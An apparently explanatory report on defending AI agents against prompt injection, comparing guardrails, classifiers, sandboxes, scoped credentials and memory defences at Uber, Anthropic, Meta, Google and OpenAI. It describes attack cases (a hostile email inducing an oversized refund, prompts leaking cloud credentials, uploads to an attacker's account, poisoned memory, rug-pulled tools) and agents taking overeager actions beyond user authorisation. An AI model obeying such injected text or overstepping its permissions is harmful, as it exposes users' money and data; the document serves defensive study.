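The shop could give the agent its own identity, with permission to issue refunds of up to $500. A trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds could then get the agent to issue one, unless the refund gate also checked who was asking. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using authority that the person or text directing it doesn't have. The shop's records would also show that the agent issued the refund, but not who asked for it.

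If the agent instead used the clerk's login, it couldn't exceed her refund limit. But it could do everything else her account allows, perhaps including changing customers' addresses, and the records wouldn't show whether she or the agent had taken an action.

Combining the two is probably better. The agent has its own identity, and for each task it also receives a temporary credential that names the clerk and allows only what that task needs. For order 4417, the credential could last ten minutes and let the agent read that order and make one refund, up to the amount due in the order record. The $450 call would then fail, because the record shows $38. Code outside the model has to set these limits, or the hostile email could influence them too. A genuine goodwill payment would need a separate route, with a manager's approval.

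Current products support parts of this, but operators have to assemble the parts themselves. According to AWS, the permissions in an agent's execution role on its platform apply to everything the agent does, and the runtime's configuration can't narrow them for a single invocation. Instead, the agent's code can request temporary credentials with tighter limits and use a different set for each tool connection.

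For tool connections, the Model Context Protocol relies on OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorisation system. The SANS Institute notes that the protocol doesn't cover how operators store, renew or govern the resulting credentials before agents receive them. It warns that every tool connection can become a confused deputy if the agent's credentials are too broad.

Ge's four-layer architecture (isolation, judge, credentials and log) applies the same idea between agents. Each credential expires and covers only the current subtask. The agents sign their messages so that the recipient can detect any alteration, and the software checks that each message has the expected format. A signature wouldn't reveal whether a hostile email had misled the sender.

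Ge ran 100 tool calls through all four layers, half of them malicious. The system blocked 96% of the malicious calls, and every block came from the judge. The other three layers added about 18 milliseconds to a median total of 980. The test therefore shows that the layers can run together with little added delay, but not that the credentials or the isolation stopped anything.

Ge relies on those two layers mainly for malicious plug-ins, such as a document summariser that also sends data to an outside address. The judges that didn't block indiscriminately caught only 75–94% of such calls in the main tests. But the 100-call trial included no plug-in attacks, so it didn't test the layers against their main threat. OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework that Ge examined in March 2026, had no limited credentials of this kind, and its isolation was optional and off by default.

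## What does it take to run a guardrail in production?

A guardrail on live traffic has to answer within a fraction of a second and keep working as the agent behind it gains new tools and prompts. Uber is one of the few companies that have published much about how they manage this. In an October 2026 paper, Pal and colleagues describe Persona Guardrail, which checks messages to and from Uber's customer-facing agents. They explain how they chose its model, how they test each change, and how they undo changes that go wrong.

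### A list of permitted requests for each agent

Uber's Persona Guardrail uses four lists in ordinary language to describe each agent's job: the requests customers may make, the requests the agent should reject, the replies it may give, and the replies it must not give. An LLM checks the customer's message against the relevant lists and outputs "allow" or "block" before the message reaches the agent. It checks the agent's reply the same way before the customer receives it.

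A list for the shop might permit questions about deliveries and requests for refunds. The guardrail would then block a harmless question about headaches because it matches nothing on the list. Pal and colleagues call such requests out-of-domain, and each team can decide whether its agent rejects them.

Uber writes the first permitted list by having an LLM analyse the agent's code, tools, system prompts and product requirements. The guardrail then runs in shadow mode, recording verdicts on real traffic without blocking anything, and the team adds legitimate requests that the first list left out. The blocked list starts from known attacks and typical out-of-domain requests.

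The researchers also tried designs that didn't use an LLM to read lists. Comparing each message with stored examples was fastest, but someone had to maintain those examples for every agent. A classifier fine-tuned on particular agents did worse on new ones. With the LLM design, a team only has to edit the lists when its agent changes.

### What the lists add

Existing benchmarks don't label whether a request falls within an agent's job, so Pal and colleagues built PAGE (Persona-Aware Guardrail Evaluation). It has 2,180 messages, a mix of user requests and agent replies, for four agents that handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. The hardest cases include 288 messages that are legitimate for one agent but out of place for another, as a hotel booking would be for the banking agent. These messages contain no suspicious wording, so a guardrail can reject them only if it takes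 the agent's job into account.

The table gives results for 2,000 of the messages, about half of which the guardrail should block.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy | False-allow rate | False-block rate | Out-of-domain messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Permitted list | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| Permitted list, revised once | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
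| Blocked list only | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Revised permitted list and blocked list | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

The classifier already caught 92.6% of overt attacks with only a general description, so most of the improvement came from out-of-domain messages. A list of attacks helped little with those messages because it doesn't define the agent's job.

The gain in accuracy comes partly from how the researchers labelled the data. They took the right answers from the same lists of what was permitted they gave the classifier, while the baseline had to infer the agent's limits from a general description. The test therefore shows that the classifier can follow a written policy, but not whether the policy covers every legitimate customer request.

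They also revised the list after studying the classifier's mistakes on the benchmark, which could have tuned it to those messages. To check, they split the data in half. The original list scored 92.4% on one half, and a version revised from the mistakes on that half scored 96.0% on the other. The improvement seems real, although many attacks in both halves came from the same templates.

Adding the blocked list raised false blocks from 3.6% to 8.2%, and the researchers concluded that the list was not a useful complement. But it also lowered the false-allow rate from 4.7% to 2.0%. The combination correctly blocked 27 more messages and wrongly blocked 46 more. On live traffic, where attacks are much rarer than in PAGE, it would block far more legitimate requests for each attack it stopped, though a bank might still accept that for large transfers.

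Uber's production policies do include blocked intents, and its agents share a central list of known attacks. Pal and colleagues don't explain why production differs from the configuration they found best, or report whether the blocked lists also increase false blocks in production.

Another 180 messages in PAGE combine a permitted request with something the agent shouldn't do, and the guardrail blocked 92.2% of these. Blocking the whole message is right when a travel booking comes with an instruction to leak data. But a customer who adds a harmless off-topic question to a booking request would probably have the booking blocked too.

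### Choosing a model that answers in 100 milliseconds

The agent can't start until the input check finishes, and the customer sees nothing until the output check does. Uber therefore aimed for 90% of calls to the guardrail model to take less than 100 milliseconds. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't meet this target consistently, because each request had to travel to an outside server. That left Uber with open models it could run on its own machines.

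| Model | Median latency | Legitimate requests approved, across three test sets | General attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77–84% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 7% |

The smallest model was the fastest, but it would have blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests. The chosen model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it runs faster than the 8-billion-parameter model, and it wrongly blocks far fewer requests. However, it let through more of the general attacks than any other candidate. Qwen3-VL-30B let through less than half as many but was too slow.

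The paper's 95-millisecond median latency comes from this comparison of models. In a later load test, the researchers ran the chosen model on a single accelerator chip and sent it 5 to 50 requests a second. The median was 19–25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within 57–61 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took more than 77 milliseconds at the lightest load and more than 104 at the heaviest. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application.

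The two medians can't describe the same set-up. Pal and colleagues say their new serving system cut latency by about 30%, which would only bring 95 milliseconds down to about 67. They say the guardrail meets its budget "with headroom" in production, but give no times. Each exchange also needs two calls, so if each call took 100 milliseconds, the customer would wait an extra 200 milliseconds.

The model is fast largely because it does little work for each request. It outputs a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of its input is fixed instructions and policy text, which the server caches in processed form instead of reprocessing for every request.

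Uber also rejects any prompt longer than 4,096 tokens without running the model, which affects 2.1% of production traffic. Uber reports a false-block rate of under 1%, but Pal and colleagues don't say whether that rate includes these prompts. If most of them are legitimate, they alone would exceed it. A shop whose customers write long complaints would need to check how many it was rejecting this way.

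### Releasing a change to the policy

Uber mainly changes the guardrail's behaviour by editing its lists, without retraining the model. A change goes through these steps:

1. Someone copies the current lists and edits the copy. The system saves the result as a frozen snapshot, so that every later step tests exactly the same policy.
2. The team runs the snapshot on three pools of examples. One contains clear cases that earlier versions handled correctly, another contains attacks and difficult borderline cases, and the last comes from live traffic. The snapshot has to meet preset thresholds on all three.
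3. A person who reviews the change independently approves or rejects it.
4. The snapshot runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and the team examines the requests on which it disagrees with the active policy.
5. The snapshot starts blocking requests in a limited rollout.
6. If nothing gets worse, it becomes the active policy. Otherwise the team stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot.

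Suppose the shop reacts to the lamp email by blocking any message that mentions management approval. The rule might pass a test on old attacks. Running it in shadow mode would show the shop, before any clerk was affected, that it would also block clerks' questions about genuine goodwill payments.

The lists are configuration, separate from the software that serves the model, so a team can change or restore one agent's policy without changing the others. Restoring a policy doesn't undo anything the agent did in the meantime, such as paying a refund.

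An entry added to the central list of known attacks takes effect for every agent, which prevents the policy drift that can occur when teams maintain separate copies. But a badly worded entry would also reach every agent, and Pal and colleagues don't explain how new entries pass through each agent's tests first. They also don't publish their thresholds or report how many changes failed at each step, so it's hard to judge how much each step contributes.

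### Measuring errors on live traffic

Shadow mode shows how often a new policy agrees with the active one, but the active one may be wrong. Suppose the active policy wrongly blocks 300 of 10,000 requests. A new policy that corrected 200 of those mistakes and changed nothing else would agree with it 98% of the time, while an exact copy that repeated all 300 would agree 100%.

To measure a guardrail's accuracy, someone has to decide the right verdict for each exchange. Uber gives a stronger LLM the agent's policy and the exchange, without the guardrail's verdict, and asks whether the policy permits the exchange. Reviewers settle the cases where the LLM and the guardrail disagree. They also check a sample of the cases where they agree, since both models may have made the same mistake. Uber keeps near-copies of a message and variants from the same attack campaign together, either in the pool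 that developers use to find problems or in the pools that test the fix. Otherwise a policy could pass by being tested on an attack it had already been edited to catch.

Pal and colleagues report that, by this method, Uber's guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate production traffic and misses less than 2% of what it should stop (the false-allow rate). These are Uber's own figures, and the company doesn't give the number of examples, the period they cover or the results for each agent. The number of attacks matters most for judging the false-allow rate. Even if the guardrail missed none, reviewers would need to confirm about 150 attacks to rule out a rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence.

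The production figures are also better than Uber's own test results, in which the same model let through 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked in PAGE and 15% of a set of general attacks. The lists may have improved since those tests, or live attacks may be cruder than the ones researchers write.

Pal and colleagues also had several LLMs, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, try to get past the guardrail over several turns. When the attacker had the full permitted list, the guardrail blocked over 85% of attempts by the most capable model. In the other conditions, it blocked at least 90%. The attacking models refused to write 17% to 71% of the first-turn attacks, so a determined person might get past the guardrail more often.

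None of these figures covers indirect injection or the tool calls an agent makes before it replies. PAGE takes its four settings from AgentDojo but doesn't run AgentDojo's tools or injection attacks. In the shop, neither check would prevent the $450 refund. Uber plans to add checks on tool calls.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have a much narrower purpose. They screen for jailbreaks aimed at getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the model may discuss, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples for the classifiers. Anthropic therefore has to retrain the classifiers when the rules change, whereas Uber can edit the text of its policy, because its model reads the policy with every request.

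*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest published version, which has two stages. A linear probe on the main model's activations screens every exchange while the model writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores. The larger classifier reads the question and answer together. Attackers had beaten an answer-only filter by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings".

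Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first version. The paper also gives a figure of 3.5%, which is relative to the compute used by an earlier classifier system, not by the model being protected.

In a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries. The first version had refused 0.38%. A more recent build of that older design refused 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the probe was added. A two-stage version without the probe refused 0.036% but needed about eight times as much compute as the new system.

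At a rate of 0.05%, Anthropic's guardrail would stop 50 of 100,000 requests, while Uber's upper limit of 1% would let its guardrail stop about 1,000. These rates can't be compared directly because the guardrails have different tasks. Most people who use Claude never ask about anything close to nerve agents, so few requests are hard for Anthropic's classifier to judge. Uber's has to decide whether every message falls within the agent's job.

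Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all eight target questions. The earlier two-stage version, which lacked the probe, had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. These counts of vulnerabilities are too small to show that the probe made the system harder to beat. Experts outside the testing programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

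Anthropic accepted many more false blocks when it launched Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, in June 2026. It said the model's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries. But Anthropic had deliberately widened what it calls the "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests it blocks to be more certain of catching dangerous ones. Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology queries.

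When Fable 5's biology safeguards blocked a request, it fell back to a less capable model, so users usually still got an answer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then spent several weeks rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's own tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. A false-block rate is partly a policy decision, so another operator with the same technology could choose a very different rate.

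### Meta's LlamaFirewall

Uber and Anthropic mostly defend against the person typing, while Meta's toolkit is also meant to catch instructions hidden in what an agent reads. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta uses the toolkit in production. The toolkit combines PromptGuard 2, the small injection classifier, with AlignmentCheck, an LLM that compares an agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. A third scanner, CodeShield, checks model-written code for insecure patterns.

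The first PromptGuard tried to detect any attempt to change an agent's goal. It raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for. Meta narrowed the second version to explicit jailbreak phrases and left subtler attacks to AlignmentCheck. Uber dealt with the same lack of context by giving its classifier a list for each agent.

The larger PromptGuard 2 model takes about 92 milliseconds to process 512 tokens on an A100 chip, and the smaller one takes about 19. CodeShield works in two stages. In Meta's internal deployments, a quick scan was enough in about 90% of cases, usually taking under 70 milliseconds. The rest needed a deeper scan and could take more than 300 milliseconds.

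Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the two injection scanners on recorded AgentDojo runs from ten models. If a scanner flagged an attack that had succeeded, they counted the attack as stopped. If it flagged a task that the agent had completed with no attack present, they counted the task as failed.

| Scanners | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
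| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

The two scanners together did better than either alone, though not quite as well as they would have if their misses were independent, in which case about 1.2% of attacks would get through. Chennabasappa and colleagues call the loss of completed tasks modest. The agents completed about a tenth fewer tasks than they would have without the scanners, and AlignmentCheck caused almost all of that loss. Few shops would accept this on every customer request, though some might for refunds.

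The recordings contain only one kind of attack, and the attackers could not respond to the scanners. AlignmentCheck was still experimental and noticeably slower than PromptGuard. Meta's use of the toolkit in production suggests that the delay and disruption are tolerable there, but Meta gives no false-block or false-allow rates from production, so it is unclear how many attacks the toolkit stops.

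### Retesting after an update

A guardrail's error rate applies only to the combination of guardrail model, prompt, policy, main model and traffic it was measured with. In Uber's comparison, different guardrail models approved anywhere from about half to nearly all of the same legitimate requests. Small changes to the prompt may also affect error rates, and could partly explain why one judge's false alarms varied so widely in Yang's tests.

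Replacing the main model can affect a guardrail even if the guardrail itself stays the same. Anthropic's probe uses the activations of one particular model, so a new model needs a newly trained probe. Uber's guardrail uses only text and would still run, but its output check would receive replies in a different style. The new model might also refuse more or fewer attacks by itself than the old one, since the two models behind WildGuard differed in this way.

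A guardrail may also need updating when the agent changes. If the shop gives its agent a tool for arranging replacements but forgets to update the permitted list, the guardrail will block customers who ask for one. Pal and colleagues list new features, new attacks, shifts in traffic and confirmed errors as reasons to revise a policy. A new model behind the agent should probably count as a reason too.

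Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list insecure updates and the lack of a way to roll them back among the weaknesses of deployed systems. They recommend safety regression tests, in which the same safety tests are rerun after each change to a model, to guard against changes that weaken its safeguards. Uber's pools of examples can be used for these tests. The shop's first test set could be small, with the lamp email and some variants, a few dozen ordinary complaints, and every request that the guardrail has wrongly blocked. It would catch large failures but would be too small to detect a rise in false blocks from 1% to 2%.

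Operators who buy their model from a supplier may not know when it changes. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that any score for Fable 5 with its classifiers running can become outdated, because Anthropic can retune them at any time. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* reports that in early tests, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with version 5.2 than with 5.1.

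Some changes have also been invisible to users. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Fable 5 launched with hidden restrictions that could alter its answers to some questions about language-model research. Anthropic withdrew them two days later, on June 10, after users complained, and said it would tell users when it blocked or rerouted a request. Those restrictions wouldn't have affected a shop's refunds, but a similar change could, and a shop that retested only after its own updates could miss it. The shop should therefore also run its tests on a regular schedule.

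## What do limits on an agent's environment prevent, and what gets through?

Regular testing can show how often a guardrail misses an attack, but the damage from a miss depends on what the agent can reach. An agent with no route to the internet can't send a customer list to an outsider, even if a hostile email contains instructions to do so. Engineers set these limits with deterministic controls such as sandboxes (restricted areas in which a program runs), virtual machines (simulated computers with their own operating systems) and rules about network connections.

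Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains how the company limits three products and how attacks got past those limits. Anthropic is describing its own products, so its claims of success need outside confirmation. Its reports of failures are more credible, because a company has little reason to invent them.

### Three products with different boundaries

Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, can write and run code. The code runs on the company's servers in a container, which is an isolated workspace. A misled agent can't damage the user's computer because none of its code runs there. But it also can't work on the user's folders, and its workspace disappears when the session ends.

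Claude Code writes and runs software on a developer's machine, where it needs the developer's files and tools to be of much use. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most developers can tell what a command does. But users approved about 93% of the requests, and within weeks Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they pile up.

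Anthropic then added a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Inside it, the agent can change files in the project folder without asking, but it has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. Developers still have to judge the exceptions, and a bad decision can let a command run outside the sandbox.

Claude Cowork does general office work for people who may not understand the commands it runs, so their approval would offer little protection. Anthropic therefore runs the agent's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can reach a folder the user chooses and a settings folder, while the user's saved credentials stay outside it. The user can also make the chosen folder read-only or prevent the agent from deleting files.

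The virtual machine is the strongest of the three boundaries on a user's own computer, but the first version ran the whole agent inside it, so the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the program that directs the agent out of the virtual machine, so that only the code the agent executes runs inside it. Anthropic says this reduced security only slightly, because the virtual machine still limits that code's access to files and the network.

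Anthropic also moved locally installed tools outside the virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the computer. These tools now run like any other software the user installs, so a company that allows Cowork because it "runs in a virtual machine" still has to decide which local tools to permit.

### What approval and classifiers miss

Most of the requests behind the 93% approval rate were probably safe, and a careful reviewer would have approved those too, so the rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that gives better evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came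 after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, though the testers weren't working on their own projects and so had less to lose than a developer at work.

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier that reviews the agent's actions. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Adding the testers' approval would have helped very little, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier let through.

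That 89% applies to commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Auto mode's main purpose is to stop overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode missed 17% of these while blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The 17% comes from 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

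*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old files without saying which ones. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that 81% of the dangerous actions got through. Some were file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without checking them with the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions that reached it.

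The miss rate therefore varies widely with the test, although Anthropic also changed the classifier between some of these tests:

| Harmful actions tested | Number | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | Not stated | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
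| Overeager actions in real sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Actions following deliberately ambiguous requests | 142 | 81% |

Prompt injection is a separate risk, and much of the defense against it comes from the model's own training. On a public benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. When they had 100 attempts and could adapt, their success rate rose to 5–6%, which is the relevant figure for a persistent attacker.

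Anthropic also commissioned a test from the company Trajectory Labs, in which three newer Claude models running in auto mode each faced 720 injection attempts, and none succeeded. The test provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with auto mode off, leaving the classifier almost nothing to stop. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model rather than the models tested.

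### Running a command before approving it

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval but asks for more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose ordinary-looking test instructions tell the agent to run a second package, which secretly steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch this, because the command looks harmless.

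*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of hidden harm. The same command may remove temporary files in one project and delete the source code in another, because its effect depends on a script stored in the project. An approver that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox with no network access. It records which files the command changes, which sensitive files it reads and which connections it attempts. An LLM compares this record with the user's task. If the LLM approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

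The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user had asked for secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, not far below the 71.6% for the same agent running without approval checks in a different test program. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier, the figure fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2% of the harmless twins. Auto mode ran with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier instead of Anthropic's own model, so these figures don't measure the product that customers use.

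The report of effects mattered more than a stricter approver. In a separate version of the test, the same LLM blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1% with it. Harm also fell with the report, from 17.6% to 7.8%.

None of the attackers in this test adapted to Caper. A malicious tool could detect the sandbox and run harmlessly until the real run, or spread the damage over several innocent-looking commands. The method also works only for effects that software can undo. The shop could use it for changes to a file, but a refund would need a simulated payment service, because a payment can't be rolled back once it has reached a customer's account.

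### Failures at Anthropic's boundaries

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three ways to make Claude Code run an attacker's code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained settings that started a command automatically. The settings reader and the trust prompt both worked as intended, but Claude Code read the settings before it asked whether the user trusted the folder.

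Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before it reads a project's settings. Current versions also limit what those settings can do. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project can't use them to turn on auto mode, and if a project tries to switch off permission checks, the session starts in manual mode.

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt read like routine task instructions but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Its defences look for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network connections could have stopped this, and it doesn't report changing the product in response.

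Staff then posted the prompt in the company's Slack workspace to discuss it, which could have exposed more agents to it. A colleague pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the team added a distinctive marker to the discussion to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Another failure involved Cowork's list of approved network addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service for Cowork to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a user's folder could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter let the files through because their destination was on the list. The virtual machine also worked as intended, since the code never left it.

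Anthropic added a filter inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the credential issued for that session, so an upload to someone else's account fails. Anthropic now describes approving an address as allowing the use of every function available there.

Anthropic also concludes from these failures that companies should distrust components they build themselves, because its standard virtual machines and containers held up while its own network filter failed. That advice is sensible, but the filter being custom-built doesn't fully explain the upload. A well-tested commercial filter with the same rule would also have let the files through, because the mistake was in what the rule allowed.

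The lamp email would get past a network limit for the same reason. Such a limit could stop the agent from sending customer records to an unknown website, but the $450 refund goes through the shop's own payment service, which the agent needs to access. A limit on the refund itself, such as a credential that allows only the $38 due, would block the overpayment.

### Activity hidden from security software

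Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs and file activity. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software couldn't inspect anything inside Cowork's virtual machine, which showed up as a single process.

Isolating an agent from the rest of the computer also prevents the computer's monitoring tools from observing it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that needs to detect attacks as they happen may prefer a weaker boundary that lets its existing software monitor the agent, or ask for live records before adopting the stronger one.

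Logs can also be hard to interpret after a successful injection. Anthropic notes that if a poisoned tool result makes an agent leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though this adds delay and misses some attacks.

### Browser agents at Google and OpenAI

A browser agent can't be isolated from the web, because its job is to visit websites, often ones where the user is logged in. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits its agent to sites relevant to the task. For each task, a gating function decides which sites the agent may read and which of those it may also click and type on. If a page contains an advert from an unrelated site, Chrome doesn't show the advert to the model.

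The gating function doesn't read web content, so a hostile page can't cause it to add another site. The User Alignment Critic, a separate model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal, doesn't read web content either and receives only a description of the action. Similarly, auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results.

This protects the checking model from hostile text, but it also prevents the model from tracing where a value came from. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job without naming it, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it. The $450 refund would get past such a check for the same reason.

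Chrome's site limits share the weakness of Cowork's approved addresses. If the agent may type on a shopping site, malicious instructions in a product review might lead it to post private information in a public review. Chrome tries to get the user's confirmation before payments, messages and other important actions, which might stop this if the user reads the request carefully. Parker says Google first released a simpler version, which tracked only the sites where the agent could act. He gives no success rates for attacks, so it's hard to compare the design's protection with Anthropic's.

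*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI's account of its own browser agent, puts more weight on training the model. It describes an LLM that OpenAI trained to find new injections. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a hostile email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks it had found.

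OpenAI argued that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. It is difficult to guarantee that nobody can mislead the model, but a company can still guarantee something narrower, such as which accounts the agent can use. Atlas, for example, has a logged-out mode in which the agent works without the user's accounts. Fortune (2025) also describes a Watch Mode, meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites.

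By March 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on limiting the damage from attacks that succeed. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so the employer also caps refunds in software. In ChatGPT and Atlas, the Safe Url feature tries to detect when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, and then asks the user or blocks the transfer. OpenAI says the check on links is meant to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a web address, but doesn't make the linked page trustworthy.

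Both browsers still depend on users to confirm some important actions, so approval fatigue could affect them too. They may reduce it by asking less often. Anthropic found that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. People may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently don't approve plans automatically.

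### Poisoned memory

Deleting an agent's container after each session removes anything an attacker left in it, but many agents now keep notes for later sessions. If a hostile instruction gets into those notes, the agent reloads it every session. Anthropic expects this problem to grow and suggests more products will need classifiers that check stored text at the start of a session.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how poisoned memory entries affect agents. In its 1,227 cases, the attacker plants text that does harm in a later task. With no defence, the ten models followed the poisoned memory in 55% to 67% of cases. GPT-5 had the highest rate, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer here.

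The researchers also tested checks that screen each entry before the agent stores it. These worked fairly well against a single false statement, such as a claim that a service had moved to the attacker's address. They often failed when the attacker spread the claim over several entries that were harmless individually. They also often failed against entries that have no effect until the agent does a particular task, such as an instruction to copy an outsider on the next monthly report.

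A stricter check can make an agent's memory useless. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested trust scores in agents that handle health records. A badly chosen threshold either rejected every entry or let subtle attacks through. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents that store and retrieve memories more readily do better on long tasks but are more exposed to poisoning.

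Another approach labels each memory with its source and uses the label to limit what the memory can authorise. The label has to stay attached when the agent rewrites the memory. Otherwise, an agent that summarises the lamp email may store the claim about management's approval as its own conclusion. An attacker could also get a trusted tool to repeat the claim, or plant several entries that seem to confirm one another.

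*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested a defence that labels text with its origin when the agent first stores it and keeps the label through such changes. No attack succeeded on any of the eight models, while existing defences let through up to 68% of the attacks that disguised the text's origin. This is the most promising result for memory, but the researchers were testing their own design. They also used different attacks from Gao and colleagues, so the result doesn't show how the defence would handle those dormant entries.

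### Tools that change after approval

A company can read the code of a tool installed on its own computers and keep using the same version. A remote tool runs on someone else's server, and its owner can change it after the company approves it. Security researchers call a malicious change like this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, notes that the software connecting agents to these tools doesn't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

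*ETDI* (2025) proposes that providers sign and number each version of a tool's definition, so that the connecting software can detect a change and ask for approval again. This would catch a new description or a request for wider permissions, but not necessarily a provider who changed the code on the server without changing the definition, which *MCP-38* lists as another form of the attack.

Anthropic continually reviews the remote tools in its own directory and advises companies to treat all others as untrusted and test them first on made-up data. However, a test cannot detect later changes, and a malicious provider could make the tool behave well until it receives real data.

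Published tests of defences against rug pulls are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, which tested a filter in a system of six agents. The filter checked the format of every message entering or leaving an agent and looked for instructions in it. Without the filter, hostile instructions in tool descriptions succeeded 42% of the time, and altered formats for tool results succeeded 38% of the time. With it, the success rate across these two attacks and two others that used outside content fell from 43% to 9.5%. The paper doesn't give separate results for each attack with the filter on, and the attackers didn't adapt to it. A false but properly formatted order total from a tool would probably get through the filter.

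### Messages from other agents

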